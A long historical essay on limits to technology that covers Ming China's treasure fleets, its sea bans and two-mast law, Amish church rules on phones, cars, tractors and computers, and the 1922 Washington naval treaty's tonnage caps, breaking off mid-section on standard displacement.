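Historians disagree about the size of the largest vessels, the "treasure ships". Zheng He's official biography describes them as 44 zhang long and 18 wide, a zhang being about three metres. Some scholars put the length at 117 to 134 metres, which would make them the largest wooden ships ever built. Columbus's flagship was 26 metres long.

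Miller points out that the details come from dubious sources, including a fantasy novel and histories written centuries later. Inscriptions from the 1430s suggest that the ships were smaller and fewer. Archaeologists who have studied the treasure shipyard and specialists in naval architecture also question whether anyone could have built a wooden ship more than 400 feet (122 metres) long. The ships' size affects how much capability China later lost. Kublai Khan, the Mongol ruler of China in the late thirteenth century, had already assembled fleets of up to 4,000 ships, and the biggest ships of his time were about 20 zhang long. If the treasure ships were only somewhat larger, they continued an old trend and were less of a technological peak than they are in the legend.

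### How the voyages ended

In 1421 lightning set fire to the Yongle emperor's new palace in Beijing and destroyed three halls, including the largest. He took the fire as a warning from heaven and invited his officials to criticise him, and many criticised the voyages. He suspended them and the building of seagoing ships, but he also imprisoned opponents of his projects. He revived the voyages early in 1424 and died about six months later.

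Yongle's son, the Hongxi emperor, owed his throne largely to the officials and promised in his first decree to end the voyages. He died within a year. The next emperor, Xuande, was more like his grandfather. He ordered a seventh voyage in 1430, immediately after the death of Xia Yuanji, a finance minister who had strongly opposed the voyages. The fleet left in 1431.

Xuande died in 1435, and his successor was eight years old. The officials who governed for the boy tried to make another voyage impossible. That spring they abolished the post of Commandant of Sea-going Vessels, and later in the year they dismissed the troops attached to it. They ordered shipyards to break up seagoing ships or convert them into "fast boats" that could not sail in deep water, supposedly to improve defences against pirates. They stopped sending tax grain to Beijing by sea and moved the marines to river transport.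 They also cancelled most state production and purchasing of silk, porcelain and ironware, which the fleets had used for trade.

These measures removed the crews, the organisation, the cargo and the existing ships, but they set no maximum size for a ship. The court could still obtain a few seagoing vessels when it wanted them. In 1439 the young emperor ordered a new one for a mission from Bengal, and in 1446 he planned to punish a senior official for delivering a ship late to envoys from the Ryukyu kingdom. He seems to have favoured overseas trade, but in 1449 the Mongols captured him in battle. The officials tightened the restrictions again under his replacement, and later emperors and eunuchs who hoped to revive the voyages all failed.

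### Why officials wanted them stopped

The officials complained that the voyages drained the country. Yongle was also building a new capital, reconstructing the Grand Canal and fighting the Mongols, and by the end of his reign the government was printing too much money and demanding too much labour. But the fleets were a fairly small part of its spending, and the historian Edward Dreyer argues that the treasury could have afforded them.

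China did not run out of wood either. Shipyards on the Yangzi had repeatedly filled orders for hundreds or thousands of ships a year in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries, and Miller thinks Yongle's demands did not greatly exceed their capacity. The government sent loggers far up the Yangzi and into Fujian, probably for masts, but contemporary accounts mention no other logging expeditions. The shipyards seem to have got most of their timber from merchants, through taxes in kind and purchases. Miller concludes that the fleets were a large but manageable burden on the forests, and that the crisis they contributed to was fiscal and political.

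Other historians attribute the withdrawal to the northern frontier, where the Mongols were the main threat to the dynasty. The frontier competed for money and attention, but Yongle led five campaigns against the Mongols and sent out six fleets in the same reign. The disaster of 1449 came 14 years after the officials had begun dismantling the navy, so it better explains why nobody revived the voyages than why they ended.

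The historian Timothy Brook argues that China no longer needed to send extravagant diplomatic missions once foreign missions were coming regularly. Under the tribute system, foreign rulers sent envoys with gifts for the emperor, and the envoys received gifts and permission to trade in return. Their regular visits may have made the fleets easier to give up. But the officials who took over in 1435 apparently wanted less of the tribute trade as well as fewer voyages. They stopped giving envoys passage home on Chinese ships and cut the parties allowed to visit the capital from hundreds of people to fewer than a dozen.

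*Maritime Exclusion Policy in Ming China and Chosŏn Korea, 1368-1450* (Siu 2022) attributes the decline of this state trade to competition for revenue between emperors and officials. At first the emperor and the government drew on the same central treasuries. Yongle put senior eunuchs in charge of these and issued special edicts allowing the eunuchs who commanded the fleets to withdraw money and goods. Whatever the fleets brought back went into stores that eunuchs controlled. The voyages could therefore make a profit for the emperor while the officials, who had to raise the money, recorded only a loss. The officials also had reason to fear that he would pay for other projects in the same way.

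The timing supports this explanation. Yongle and Xuande, both strong rulers, restarted the voyages. Hongxi depended on the officials and stopped them, and the officials got their way when the emperor was a child. Besides saving money, the officials reduced the court's control over it. In 1435 they audited the palace and took control of the treasuries from the eunuchs. The next year they assigned the emperor a separate fund, equal to 15 percent of the empire's tax grain and paid in silver, so that he could no longer draw freely on public money.

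A struggle over revenue probably explains why the officials were so thorough, but a government short of money would have built fewer ships even if eunuchs had never commanded a fleet. Miller finds cuts in almost every state institution in the decade after Yongle's death. The cuts also reached ordinary transport ships, and between 1436 and 1450 the court reduced the yearly quota at one shipyard by 70 percent.

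### The ban on private voyages

In 1371 the first Ming emperor, Hongwu, forbade people on the coast to go to sea privately. Zurndorfer (2023), in *Human Trafficking and Piracy in Early Modern East Asia*, describes the ban as his response to raiders from Japan who stole grain and kidnapped villagers to sell as slaves. In the same order, he enrolled 111,730 former rebel soldiers and boat people in the army. Some of the boat people had rebelled a few years earlier and brought the raiders in.

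Historians often date the ban on private trade to this order, but Danjō Hiroshi's 2004 paper on how the idea of a Ming "sea ban" developed, *明代海禁概念の成立とその背景*, argues that the order was at first purely a coastal defence measure. A separate article of the Ming Code, the dynasty's basic law, dealt with merchants. It prescribed 100 blows with a heavy stick for taking horses, silk and certain other goods abroad without permission, strangulation for taking people or weapons, and beheading for leaking state secrets. Merchants who followed the rules could still trade until 1374, when the government closed the three offices that supervised overseas trade. After that, the only legal foreign trade was the kind that came with tribute missions.

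Siu argues that the court wanted the ban not only for defence but also to maximise its own revenue from trade, establish its authority on the coast and stop firearms technology from spreading abroad. The state could charge more for Chinese goods if nobody else was selling them. On this view, the ban on private trade complemented Zheng He's fleets, because it protected a monopoly that they exploited.

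People in the sixteenth century often said that under Hongwu "not an inch of plank" could go to sea. Danjō thinks the phrase exaggerated a strict policy of the 1380s, when the government moved entire island populations to the mainland. Both sides in the later debate about the ban quoted it. But even in 1371, Hongwu complained that two army officers in Fujian had secretly sent people overseas to trade.

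### What the two-mast law forbade

The claim that Ming China made it a capital crime to build a ship with more than two masts seems to come from a real law of 1500, although it is unclear who first stated it that way. Nobody could amend the Ming Code, so the government supplemented it with articles that had equal force. Danjō reproduces the article on going to sea, which distinguishes several kinds of conduct.

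| Conduct | Consequence under the 1500 law |
| --- | --- |
| Building an irregular large ship with two or more masts and taking prohibited goods abroad to trade, or conspiring with pirates | Death for the main offender, and frontier military service for the household |
| Hiring out a large ship to people who go to sea, for a share of the foreign goods | Frontier military service |
| Secretly buying 1,000 jin (about 600 kilograms) or more of foreign pepper or sappanwood, a dyewood, for resale | Frontier military service and loss of the goods |
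| Fishing or gathering firewood near the shore in a small single-masted boat | No penalty, and patrols must leave the crew alone |

The law applied to ships with two or more masts, a slightly lower threshold than in the popular version. More importantly, the death penalty was for people who built such a ship and then smuggled goods or joined pirates, not for building one alone. An owner who hired out a large ship to smugglers faced military service instead, which would make little sense if building the ship had already been a capital crime. The word "irregular" also implies that some large ships were acceptable. The law dealt with ships that people built on their own authority, so it did not limit the designs of the state shipyards.

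The rule somewhat resembled a cap on capability. Officials presumably cared whether a ship could carry a useful cargo to a foreign country, and the number of masts was a proxy that a patrol could check from a distance. But the article punished a kind of trade, and the masts helped identify the people involved in it.

Other orders came closer to restricting ships themselves. In 1404, after reports that people in Fujian were sailing abroad and turning to piracy, the court banned private seagoing ships and told their owners to convert them into "flat-headed" boats, presumably because these handled badly on the open sea. Many people evidently ignored the order, because in 1433 the emperor complained that officers, soldiers and civilians were secretly building seagoing ships and pretending to be on government business. The Ministry of Justice issued an order against two-masted ships in 1525, and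 a ban on fishing boats followed in 1551.

A revised law of 1585 kept the two-mast rule but exempted ships licensed to sail abroad. It also introduced the death penalty for anyone who took the lead in building seagoing ships and selling them to foreigners. These foreigners were mainly Japanese, and Danjō suggests that the government had come to regard the ships as military equipment. By then the law looked more like a control on arms exports than a limit on shipbuilding.

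### How the trade ban broke down

After the state voyages ended, some local officials saw less reason to keep private boats in port. In 1431 Xuande had refused Zhejiang province's request to let coastal people fish, because he was planning another expedition. In 1437 the officials governing for his son approved the same request from a neighbouring region. Fishing was useful cover for foreign trade, and the court began to discover smuggling gangs in the same decade. Most smuggling cases in the Veritable Records between 1368 and 1529 involved local officials or military officers.

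Piracy grew along with smuggling. In 1449 a rebel leader, Huang Xiaoyang, attacked the coast with more than 300 seagoing ships and besieged Guangzhou, the main city of the far south, for months. The court was fighting the Mongols in the north and wanted peace on the coast, so it renewed the ban that year and again in 1452, 1459 and 1460. Danjō, who counts nine such orders between 1381 and 1459, doubts that they achieved much by the end. Coastal garrisons were short of men, and their warships were rotting. The orders then became rare because the government could no longer enforce them, while smuggling kept growing.

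Local authorities meanwhile made exceptions. Coastal shipping became legal in Fujian in 1452 and in Zhejiang in 1472, and from the 1490s Guangdong at times admitted foreign merchants who had not come on tribute missions. Rich families in the coastal provinces were soon trading overseas in very large ships. *Boundaries and Beyond* (Ng, 2017) reports that eight to ten Chinese junks called at Malacca, on the Malay Peninsula, every year in the early sixteenth century. Tomé Pires, a Portuguese official who lived there from 1512, wrote that the governors of Guangzhou charged more for a licence to sail than merchants could afford. But Malacca employed a separate harbour master for ships from China, so many merchants evidently paid bribes or left secretly instead.

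In 1547 the court seriously tried to enforce the ban and sent an official named Zhu Wan to the coast. The next year his forces destroyed the smugglers' base at Shuangyu, an island harbour in Zhejiang, and blocked its entrance with stones and tree trunks. Leading families who profited from the trade used their influence in Beijing to have him removed, and he poisoned himself. Many smugglers then turned to raiding. The "Japanese pirates" who attacked the coast in the 1550s included large numbers of Chinese, and several of their most powerful leaders had once been legitimate merchants.

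The argument over the ban lasted for years. Opponents said that it turned traders into pirates, while defenders thought that open ports would bring more disorder and did not want to abandon the founding emperor's policy. According to Fan Jinmin's *販番販到死方休*, a study of smuggling cases after 1567, a county magistrate in Fujian who had seen the illegal trade first-hand asked for permission to open it. The provincial governor passed the request to the court, which agreed in 1567 to let Chinese merchants sail from the port of Yuegang to South-East Asia.

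Trade with Japan remained illegal, and Fan finds that smuggling to Japan grew after 1567, especially from the later part of the Wanli emperor's reign (1573–1620). On the legal routes, the government replaced the ban with a limit on the number of voyages. For example, it issued 16 permits a year for voyages to Luzon in the Philippines, but Spanish records from Manila show that many more ships arrived. Piracy still declined, partly because many former smugglers could now make a living legally.

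### Portuguese guns and galleys

The Ming court accepted the weapons that Europeans brought to its ports, which suggests that it was not trying to hold naval technology at a fixed level. Ng describes how a Portuguese squadron sailed up to Guangzhou in 1517 and fired its cannon as a salute, which astonished the Chinese officials. The embassy it carried ended badly, partly because another Portuguese captain had built a fort on an island near the city and defied local officials. In January 1521 the emperor approved a proposal to forbid all foreign trade except through tribute missions.

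Only four years later, the government was building the *wugongchuan*, or "centipede ship", a new type of galley armed with guns and modelled on Portuguese galleys. According to *The Wugongchuan and the Portuguese* (2003), an official named Wang Hong proposed it and the court told Nanjing to build it for defence. A Ming shipyard manual gives its length as 8 zhang, or about 24 metres. The Chinese text is ambiguous about whether the order was for one ship or several. The yard stopped building the type in 1534. The experiment was brief, but no rule against foreign designs had prevented it.

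Portuguese guns stayed in use much longer. The Chinese named one type of cannon *folangji*, their word for the Portuguese, and were using it on warships in the 1520s. By the late sixteenth century a typical warship from Fujian carried a heavy cannon, a mortar, six *folangji* and three smaller guns, along with 60 fire lances, an older Chinese weapon. The government also encouraged imports of foreign muskets. When Japan invaded Korea in the 1590s, Ming commanders quickly realised they had the advantage at sea.

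The Ming navy had declined in the meantime. By the middle of the fifteenth century it was at most half its former size, and by the early sixteenth it struggled even against pirates. Miller's evidence suggests that a lack of money limited it more than any rule about ships. The price of a fast warship from the main Nanjing yard rose from 100 taels of silver to 150 by 1521, almost entirely because timber had become more expensive, while the shipyards depended on taxes with fixed quotas. Officials responded in the 1540s by improving how they bought wood. They introduced standard measures and price lists, branded each log with its size and published diagrams of the parts of each type of ship.

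Shipwrights probably lost experience in building the largest vessels because the state, the main buyer, had stopped ordering them. Smaller seagoing ships had plenty of other buyers, many of them smugglers. Chinese designs were still good enough that Japanese shipbuilders adopted them around 1500 to make their own flat-bottomed ships faster and more seaworthy.

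## How Amish churches decide which technology to allow

The Amish are a Christian group whose ancestors began settling in Pennsylvania in the early 1700s. They wear plain clothes, speak a German dialect, worship in their homes and travel by horse and buggy. About 421,200 of them lived in North America in June 2026, according to the *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026) from Elizabethtown College's Young Center. Amish congregations make their own rules, which every adult member has promised to obey, whereas the Ming and Tokugawa governments imposed limits on subjects who had little say in them.

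The Amish choose technology selectively and readily buy gas grills and modern shop tools, according to *Technology*, another guide from Elizabethtown College's Young Center. Tenner (2005), in *Plain Technology*, describes fibreglass buggies and farmers enthusiastic about herbicides and genetically modified seeds. Many outsiders wrongly think the Amish have frozen their technology at a nineteenth-century level. Few Amish rules cap a device's power or speed. Most govern who owns it, where people keep it and what it connects them to.

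### The church district and its rules

An Amish congregation is called a church district and generally consists of 20 to 40 households. There are 3,285 districts in North America, and no central authority governs them. Each has its own Ordnung (German for "order"), a set of rules about clothing, technology, media and leisure. The Ordnung is usually unwritten, and members learn it by practice and word of mouth. The Old Order Amish are the mainstream of the movement. According to *Regulations*, also from Elizabethtown College's Young Center, they forbid members to own cars, televisions, radios or personal computers, to take electricity from public lines, to attend high school or to join the military.

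Church leaders update their congregation's rules, called the Ordnung, as new issues arise, usually after hearing from members. Contentious subjects such as mobile phones go to a members' meeting. The whole congregation affirms the Ordnung twice a year, before the spring and autumn communion services, so in principle every rule needs renewed support each time.

Children are not bound by their parents' promise. At about 16 they begin *rumspringa* ("running around"), when some try out cars and computers. In their late teens or early twenties they decide whether to be baptised, which includes a vow to obey the Ordnung. People who never join keep some contact with their families, but those who join and later leave face excommunication and shunning, which often isolates them completely, as Greksa and Korbin (2002) explain in *Key Decisions in the Lives of the Old Order Amish*.

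### How a new device gets a ruling

Leaders of Amish churches usually decide whether a new technology is acceptable only after members have tried it, according to Donald Kraybill, a sociologist who has studied the Amish for decades. Michigan Public's *Amish Community Not Anti-Technology, Just More Thoughtful*, which reports his account, also quotes a deli owner in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, who followed the advice to be neither the first nor the last in the neighbourhood to adopt something new.

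A technology can spread after one member uses it without the church's approval. In *Critical Making*, the media scholar Lindsay Ems describes a minister and businessman in Indiana whom she calls Noah. About twenty years earlier, when he was still farming, Noah attached a petrol engine to a corn picker, although his church expected people to pick corn using only horses and human effort. He picked his own corn and his brother-in-law's, and both men got into trouble. "The next year, everyone had an engine hooked to their corn picker," he said. His father had once tried the same thing, when everyone else was husking corn by hand, and had not repeated it. The engine was much the same both times, so the difference was probably that Noah's neighbours were ready to copy him.

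Some decisions take longer and cause more conflict. *Amish Workarounds* (Ems, 2014) summarises research by Dachang Cong on kerosene refrigerators, which divided a settlement in northern Indiana in the 1980s. Most members favoured them, but some church leaders objected. Many churches accepted the refrigerators, one conservative bishop lost his position, and a small group left to form a stricter community in southern Michigan.

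Cong's explanation was that a refrigerator did not affect the features that members considered essential: worship at home, buggies, horses in the fields, plain clothes, and life without cars or grid electricity. Outsiders can see all of these, but they would have to enter the kitchen to see a refrigerator. The visible rules show who is Amish and are much easier to enforce, because a church can learn that a member has bought a car without inspecting the farm.

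### The telephone, the car, the tractor and the grid

According to Kraybill, the test for a new technology is whether it will "bolster our life together" or tear the community apart. How advanced the device is matters much less. Four long-standing compromises show how churches apply this test, although the details vary between districts.

| Technology | What churches commonly allow | What they commonly forbid | Main concern |
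| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Telephone | A shared phone in an outbuilding, or one in a shop | A phone in the house | Interruptions to family life |
| Car | Riding in a car that an outsider owns and drives | Owning or driving one | Members drifting apart |
| Tractor | Using it at the barn | Using it in the fields | The end of farming with horses |
| Electricity | Batteries, generators and solar panels | A connection to the public grid | Dependence on the outside world, and what comes into the home |

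The historian Diane Zimmerman Umble, whose work Ems also reviews, found that many Amish in Pennsylvania at first saw the telephone as a threat, but over the twentieth century came to think of it as necessary for business and for reaching doctors, friends and relatives. A phone in a shed is as useful as one in the kitchen but doesn't interrupt family meals. Keeping the telephone out of the house is still common enough that Stone, Anderson and Thiehoff (2025), in *Amish fertility in the United States*, used the absence of a household telephone to help identify likely Amish households in national survey data from 2000 to 2021.

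Owning cars would let members live, work and make friends far from their congregation, while relying on horses keeps them near it. A hired car is just as fast, but members have to find a driver, arrange each trip and pay for it. This presumably discourages casual trips while still letting people visit a distant hospital or attend a funeral. Some churches also let a business lease a vehicle, as long as someone who is not Amish drives it.

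The rule on tractors is the hardest to explain. The Young Center mentions it among the distinctions that puzzle outsiders and says only that such distinctions have helped slow social change. A tractor at the barn is essentially a stationary engine, and churches also allow stationary diesel engines. In the field, a tractor would replace the horses and some of the people who work with them. With rubber tyres, it could also carry its driver to town. That would explain why some churches that accept tractors insist on steel wheels, and why Tenner found a general ban on rubber tyres in Amish farming.

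Amish farm machinery kept improving despite the ban on tractors in the fields, as metalworkers worked on horse-drawn equipment instead. Tenner describes a plough whose outside wheel charges a hydraulic cylinder as it turns, so the farmer can raise and lower the blade with little effort. Amish shops also sell such machines to other farmers, sometimes fitted with the rubber tyres that their own churches forbid.

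Battery power is more local and easier to control than grid power. Bishops have generally let shops use inverters, which turn a battery's 12-volt current into the 110-volt current an ordinary cash register needs, so voltage is not the issue. Leon, a bishop and furniture maker whom Ems interviewed, used a diesel generator in a shed to power the fluorescent lights and modern power tools in his large workshop. He liked that the power was not always on. At home, an unlimited supply might bring in television, radio and the internet.

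Grid electricity is a poor proxy for these influences now that a phone with a small battery can show films, though it was a good one when a television needed a wall socket. Ems saw the problem in one couple's bedroom, where a car battery fitted with a phone charger stood beside the bed, about five feet from the baby's crib. The household could comply fully with the rule on electricity and still be exposed to most of what the rule was meant to keep out.

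### Phones and computers at work

Most of the detailed evidence on these newer devices comes from Ems. The 2014 study drew on interviews in 2011 and 2012 with five business owners in one large settlement in northern Indiana. All five were ministers, deacons or bishops, and one of them had introduced Ems to the other four. Later work extended this to 34 interviews in two Indiana settlements and added advertisements from an Amish trade journal. Ems's essay for MIT Press, *How the Amish Let Technology in Without Letting It Take Over*, draws on three years of visits and about 30 interviews. These accounts overlap, so they are closer to one long study than to three independent ones. They also concern successful businessmen in a fairly permissive region, who had more reason than most Amish people to want computers.

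The early study identified two kinds of workaround. In one, people use a new tool but restrict what it can do or when they use it. In the other, they ask a trusted outsider to use it for them, for example to build a website or file taxes online.

About 100 construction crews left one Amish settlement every day and needed to make calls. Several ministers wanted members to give up mobile phones because they feared that private messages would help people conduct affairs and that smartphones would give them access to pornography. The alternative was the "black-box phone", an ordinary desk telephone with a box that connected it to the mobile network and drew power from a vehicle's cigarette lighter. It could not send texts or go online, and it was awkward to carry. Crew members shared it and could overhear one another's calls.

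Amish and Mennonite suppliers have treated computers similarly. In 2005 Allen Hoover, a Mennonite from a horse-and-buggy church, created the Classic Word Processor, which handled documents, spreadsheets and invoices but had no modem, sound, photographs or games. Such computers can be quite powerful for permitted tasks, since their makers restrict functions without limiting processor speed. A furniture maker whose customers had started ordering online used a service that turned their emails into faxes.

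Noah's construction company went further. After underpricing its goods and losing $200,000, the owners installed inventory software on a computer without internet access. Noah thought a minister should not lead the company any deeper into computing, so his partner Dan began buying the equipment instead. Dan's father, a bishop who also worked there, then told them they could not keep going like that, so they gave all the computers and software to an outside supplier with a Mennonite background. There was no written contract, and the machines stayed on the same desks.

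Noah said the arrangement copied the rule on cars, which members may use but not own. The supplier could in theory take back the computers at any time, but he had no reason to harm a good customer. Transferring ownership hardly limited what the company could do, and one employee designed buildings on one screen while checking his email on another. Noah called the arrangement cumbersome and perhaps a little silly, but he felt guilty about using the computers and agreed that the guilt might make him use them less.

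Ems argues that such arrangements are not loopholes, because they remind people of their values and grow out of conversation within the church. This case partly supports her argument, since a bishop intervened and the owners changed course. But the company kept its computers out of customers' sight, and Ems repeatedly met people who owned mobile phones despite their churches' rules against them. Some of them may have had their leaders' quiet approval. Even so, if a church forbids phones but takes no action against members who own them, its rule is much weaker in practice than the one members affirm twice a year.

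The move out of farming has increased the pressure on these rules. In the settlement around Holmes County, Ohio, 71 percent of men farmed or worked on farms in 1965, but only 11.4 percent of household heads did so in 2025, according to Amish America's *6 Things You Probably Didn't Know About Ohio's Largest Amish Community*. Even among bishops there, fewer than one in five now farms, so the men who decide about business technology increasingly work in trades that use it.

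Churches also limit the size of businesses, which is closer to a true cap than anything they do about machines. Tenner found that Amish shops tended to have ten employees or fewer, and bishops often made owners sell firms that outgrew the limit. The limit must vary, because Michigan Public describes an Amish shop in Lancaster County with 19 employees.

Churches have changed other limits as well. Some families power household appliances with solar panels, which a few members call "God's grid". Kraybill wrote in 2001 of communities that allowed rollerblades but not bicycles, and some Ohio churches now accept electric bicycles. Artificial intelligence may be the next technology to gain acceptance. *Why the Amish Are Falling in Love With AI*, an article listed on the reading site ponder, describes some groups in one heavily Amish Ohio county as "all-in on ChatGPT".

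### Who stays and who leaves

In 1932 Lyle Fletcher, a geography student who had studied the Holmes County Amish for his thesis, doubted that their way of life could survive the car and good roads. The settlement has since grown from about 13 districts to well over 250. The total Amish population grew by 32 percent between 2017 and 2026.

Almost all of this growth comes from births. Cory Anderson, a demographer at Penn State, estimates that Amish women have 6.1 children on average and that about 85 percent of people born Amish remain. Amish America's *Study: Only 154 People Have Joined the Amish in Nearly a Century* reports that Anderson and Stephanie Thiehoff searched 71 church directories, covering roughly 90 percent of the Amish, and identified only 154 people who had joined from outside over that period. This growth therefore shows that Amish parents pass on their way of life successfully,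 but not that it attracts outsiders.

Children have also become less likely to leave the Amish. Greksa and Korbin used a 1993 directory to trace 3,768 adult children from the Geauga County, Ohio, settlement. About 30 percent of those born between 1928 and 1937 had left, compared with 5 percent of those born between 1958 and 1967. Some of the younger group may have left later, but most people who leave do so as young adults. Men were moving from farms into factories and construction during the same decades, so more contact with outsiders evidently did not lead more people to leave.

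Stricter groups keep more of their children than lenient ones. Hickey (2011), in *The Retention of Young People by the Quakers and the Amish*, gives figures for three Ohio groups in 2005, taken from research by Charles Hurst and David McConnell. Combining them with birth rates from the 2025 Holmes County directory gives a rough idea of how fast each group can grow:

children who stay = births per woman × share of children who stay

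| Group, from stricter to more lenient | Births per woman | Share who stay | Children who stay, per woman |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Andy Weaver | 7.8 | 97% | 7.6 |
| Old Order | 6.1 | 86% | 5.2 |
| New Order | 5.8 | 60% | 3.5 |

The two sets of figures are 20 years apart, so the last column is only an illustration. All three groups stay well above the two children per couple needed to replace the parents, but the strictest grows far more. *Amish Population Pyramids* (Colyer, Stein and colleagues, 2022) found a similar pattern in the ages of church members in Holmes County, where the Andy Weaver and Old Order churches were expanding rapidly and the New Order was growing more slowly.

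The national picture is similar. In their 2013 book *The Amish*, Kraybill, Karen Johnson-Weiner and Steven Nolt identified 40 distinct groups across the whole movement. Fewer than 6 percent of children left the more traditional groups, compared with about half in the most progressive, according to the Associated Press' *New research shows diversity among US Amish groups*. Kraybill said leaving is a smaller change for children in lenient groups because their lives already resemble those in related churches that permit cars.

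The comparison cannot show whether strict technology rules hold a community together, because strict groups differ in other ways too. Amish America's *Who are the Andy Weaver Amish?* reports that the Andy Weaver churches also practise stricter shunning and do not let young people keep cars at home. Their children may be less prepared for life outside and more afraid of it. Hickey points out that there is no control group of Amish children who finished high school to compare them with. A high retention rate could reflect contentment, a lack of alternatives or, most likely, some of both.

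The persistence of the buggy in Amish statistics is also partly a matter of definition, because the Young Center's figures cover only groups that use horses and buggies. The Beachy Amish, who formed after a 1927 division in Pennsylvania, kept plain dress but soon adopted cars and electricity, according to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Amish Timeline*. The Young Center therefore does not count them as Amish. Several new factions have recently formed in Lancaster County, some of them much more progressive. If any of them adopts cars, it will also drop out of the total, as Amish America's *The Amish Now Live In Mexico* (2026) notes.

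### Outsiders, splits and competition

Critics can fairly object that the Amish rely on other people to own the cars they hire and the computers they borrow. A rule that lets people use a car but not own one cannot work if everybody adopts it, because nobody would have a car to provide the ride.

The Amish can reply that their dependence is deliberate and limited. A car is less tempting when somebody else owns it, and the inconvenience is part of the purpose. They also rely on hospitals less than one might expect. *Living the Good Life?* found that the Lancaster County Amish had markedly lower hospital discharge rates than other white Americans in 2002–2004. Amish men born between 1890 and 1921 had outlived the men in a comparison group from Massachusetts, and Amish women had lived about as long as the women in that group. This answers the charge of hypocrisy fairly well, but it does not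 show that a whole country could live by the same rules.

Defence is a harder case. The Amish refuse military service and are protected by a state that has an army. As pacifists, they can accept the risk of being defenceless, which few governments would do. They also need that state to tolerate them. CBN News' *Amish Man Reportedly Jailed Over Electronic Permit* (September 2026) described a dispute in Minnesota in which the Amish community accused local officials of unfair policies.

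Another objection is that the rules look more successful than they are because people who dislike them go elsewhere. In most of Greksa and Korbin's age groups, 14 to 20 percent of adult children had moved to another Amish settlement, and wanting stricter or looser rules is one of the two main reasons people give for such moves. Families with a child who had left the Amish were about twice as likely as other families to have a child who had moved to another settlement. Not every split concerns technology, however. *Realignment and Division in the Amish Community of Allen County, Indiana* describes one that involved rebaptism, shunning and the language of services.

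Moving and splitting let people disagree without giving up Amish life, which is probably one reason the system has lasted. As a result, a district's obedience partly reflects who has stayed in it. Leaving the Amish entirely is much harder than moving. A person with eight years of schooling who may lose contact with parents and siblings is not in a good position to disobey, and Ems acknowledges that shunning can be devastating.

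The Amish also have an advantage over the Tokugawa shoguns in that someone who breaks the rules doesn't become a threat to the others. A lord with a fleet of large ships might have overthrown the government, but a tractor only helps a farmer plough faster, so his church can take years to decide what to do about him.

The rules have changed most for businesses, which have to compete. A customer who cannot reach a builder by phone will call another one. The owner of the 19-person shop in Lancaster County said his firm could compete without grid electricity, but it used solar panels, a diesel generator and a website that an outside company maintained. Leon's church also made an exception for his work. Many Amish people object to photographs as graven images, and Leon would not hang pictures of his family on the wall, but his church let him have his picture taken for the passport he needed to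 work in Canada.

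## The naval treaties of Washington and London, 1922 to 1936

In February 1922 the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed a treaty in Washington that limited the total tonnage of each navy's battleships and aircraft carriers, as well as the size and guns of individual ships. A treaty signed in London in 1930 extended the system to smaller warships, and another signed there in 1936 loosened it. These governments were limiting weapons they might use against each other, so a navy that kept to the limits could lose a war to one that hadn't.

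### Why five powers accepted limits

After the First World War, the three largest navies seemed about to start a new arms race. President Woodrow Wilson urged Congress to fund 156 warships, partly to win concessions from other governments, according to American Foreign Relations' *Arms Control and Disarmament*. Japan was building towards a fleet of eight new battleships and eight new battlecruisers, faster ships with similar guns. Britain would once have outbuilt both countries, but the war had left it nearly bankrupt, as the warship blog Naval Gazing's *The Washington Naval Treaty* (2018) explains.

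None of the five governments was keen to pay for this race. Somogyi and Blanton (2022), in *The Washington Naval Treaty*, a history written for the US Navy, think money mattered most. France and Italy had war damage to repair, Japan had chronic economic difficulties and the United States was in recession. Many voters also blamed the pre-war arms races for the war. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Disarmament in Perspective* (1968), a study of agreements between the wars, found that the push for naval limits nearly always came from civilian leaders rather than naval officers.

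Costlow (2022) argues in *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary* that arms control mostly endorses decisions that governments have already made at home. Britain fits this description well. In 1919 its government told the armed forces to budget on the assumption that there would be no major war for ten years.

The American Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, opened the Washington conference in November 1921 with an unexpectedly detailed plan for all the powers to stop building capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) for ten years and scrap many of those they had. Japan objected because Hughes was offering it 60 percent of the strength of the American or British fleet, and its navy had calculated that it needed 70 percent to win a war in the western Pacific. As a reader points out in the comments on Naval Gazing, American codebreakers had read the Japanese delegation's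 instructions and knew it would accept 60 percent if it had to.

Japan accepted the limits in return for a promise by the three Pacific powers not to build new bases or fortifications on most of their islands in the region. It also insisted on keeping the *Mutsu*, a new battleship that schoolchildren had helped to pay for. To balance this, the United States finished two similar ships and Britain gained the right to build two new ones.

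### What the 1922 treaty capped

The treaty text, printed in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922), set the following totals in tons of 2,240 pounds (1,016 kilograms).

| Country | Capital ships, total tons | Ships of maximum size that fit | Aircraft carriers, total tons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 525,000 | 15 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 15 | 135,000 |
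| Japan | 315,000 | 9 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 5 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 5 | 60,000 |

No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry a gun larger than 16 inches. With a few exceptions, nobody could start building one before November 1931, and after that a navy could only replace ships that were 20 years old. The size limit did not apply to ships that the treaty let navies keep, so Britain kept the 41,200-ton *Hood*.

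A carrier could displace up to 27,000 tons, but each country could build two of up to 33,000 tons from the hulls of capital ships it would otherwise have had to scrap. Carriers could not have guns larger than 8 inches. Without that limit, a country might have built a battleship with a flight deck and classified it as a carrier.

All other warships had to stay within 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, but a navy could have as many of them as it liked. Hughes had wanted to cap the totals for these classes too. Britain refused because it believed it needed 70 cruisers, the medium-sized warships that patrolled its trade routes, and France opposed limits on submarines. The negotiators based the 10,000-ton figure on Britain's existing *Hawkins* class, which Britain did not want to lose.

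The treaty also restricted improvements to old ships. A navy could add up to 3,000 tons of protection against aircraft and submarines to each capital ship, but it could not change the side armour or the main guns. Better aiming equipment was making it possible to hit targets further away, but older guns had to tilt higher to reach them. The United States at first thought the treaty forbade modifying the guns to do this, but later adopted Britain's view that it did not.

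### Standard displacement and the fuel problem

A ship's displacement is the weight of water it pushes aside, which equals the weight of the ship. This changes as the crew uses up fuel and food, so the negotiators had to decide what a ship should be carrying when it was measured. They invented "standard displacement", the weight of a ship with its crew, guns, ammunition, food and drinking water on board, but without the fuel and spare boiler water it would carry at sea.

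The American delegates had objected to counting fuel because their ships had to cross the Pacific. An Italian ship built for the Mediterranean could carry much less fuel and use the weight for guns and armour instead. The effect is easy to calculate:

weight available for the ship itself = tonnage limit − fuel that counts towards the limit

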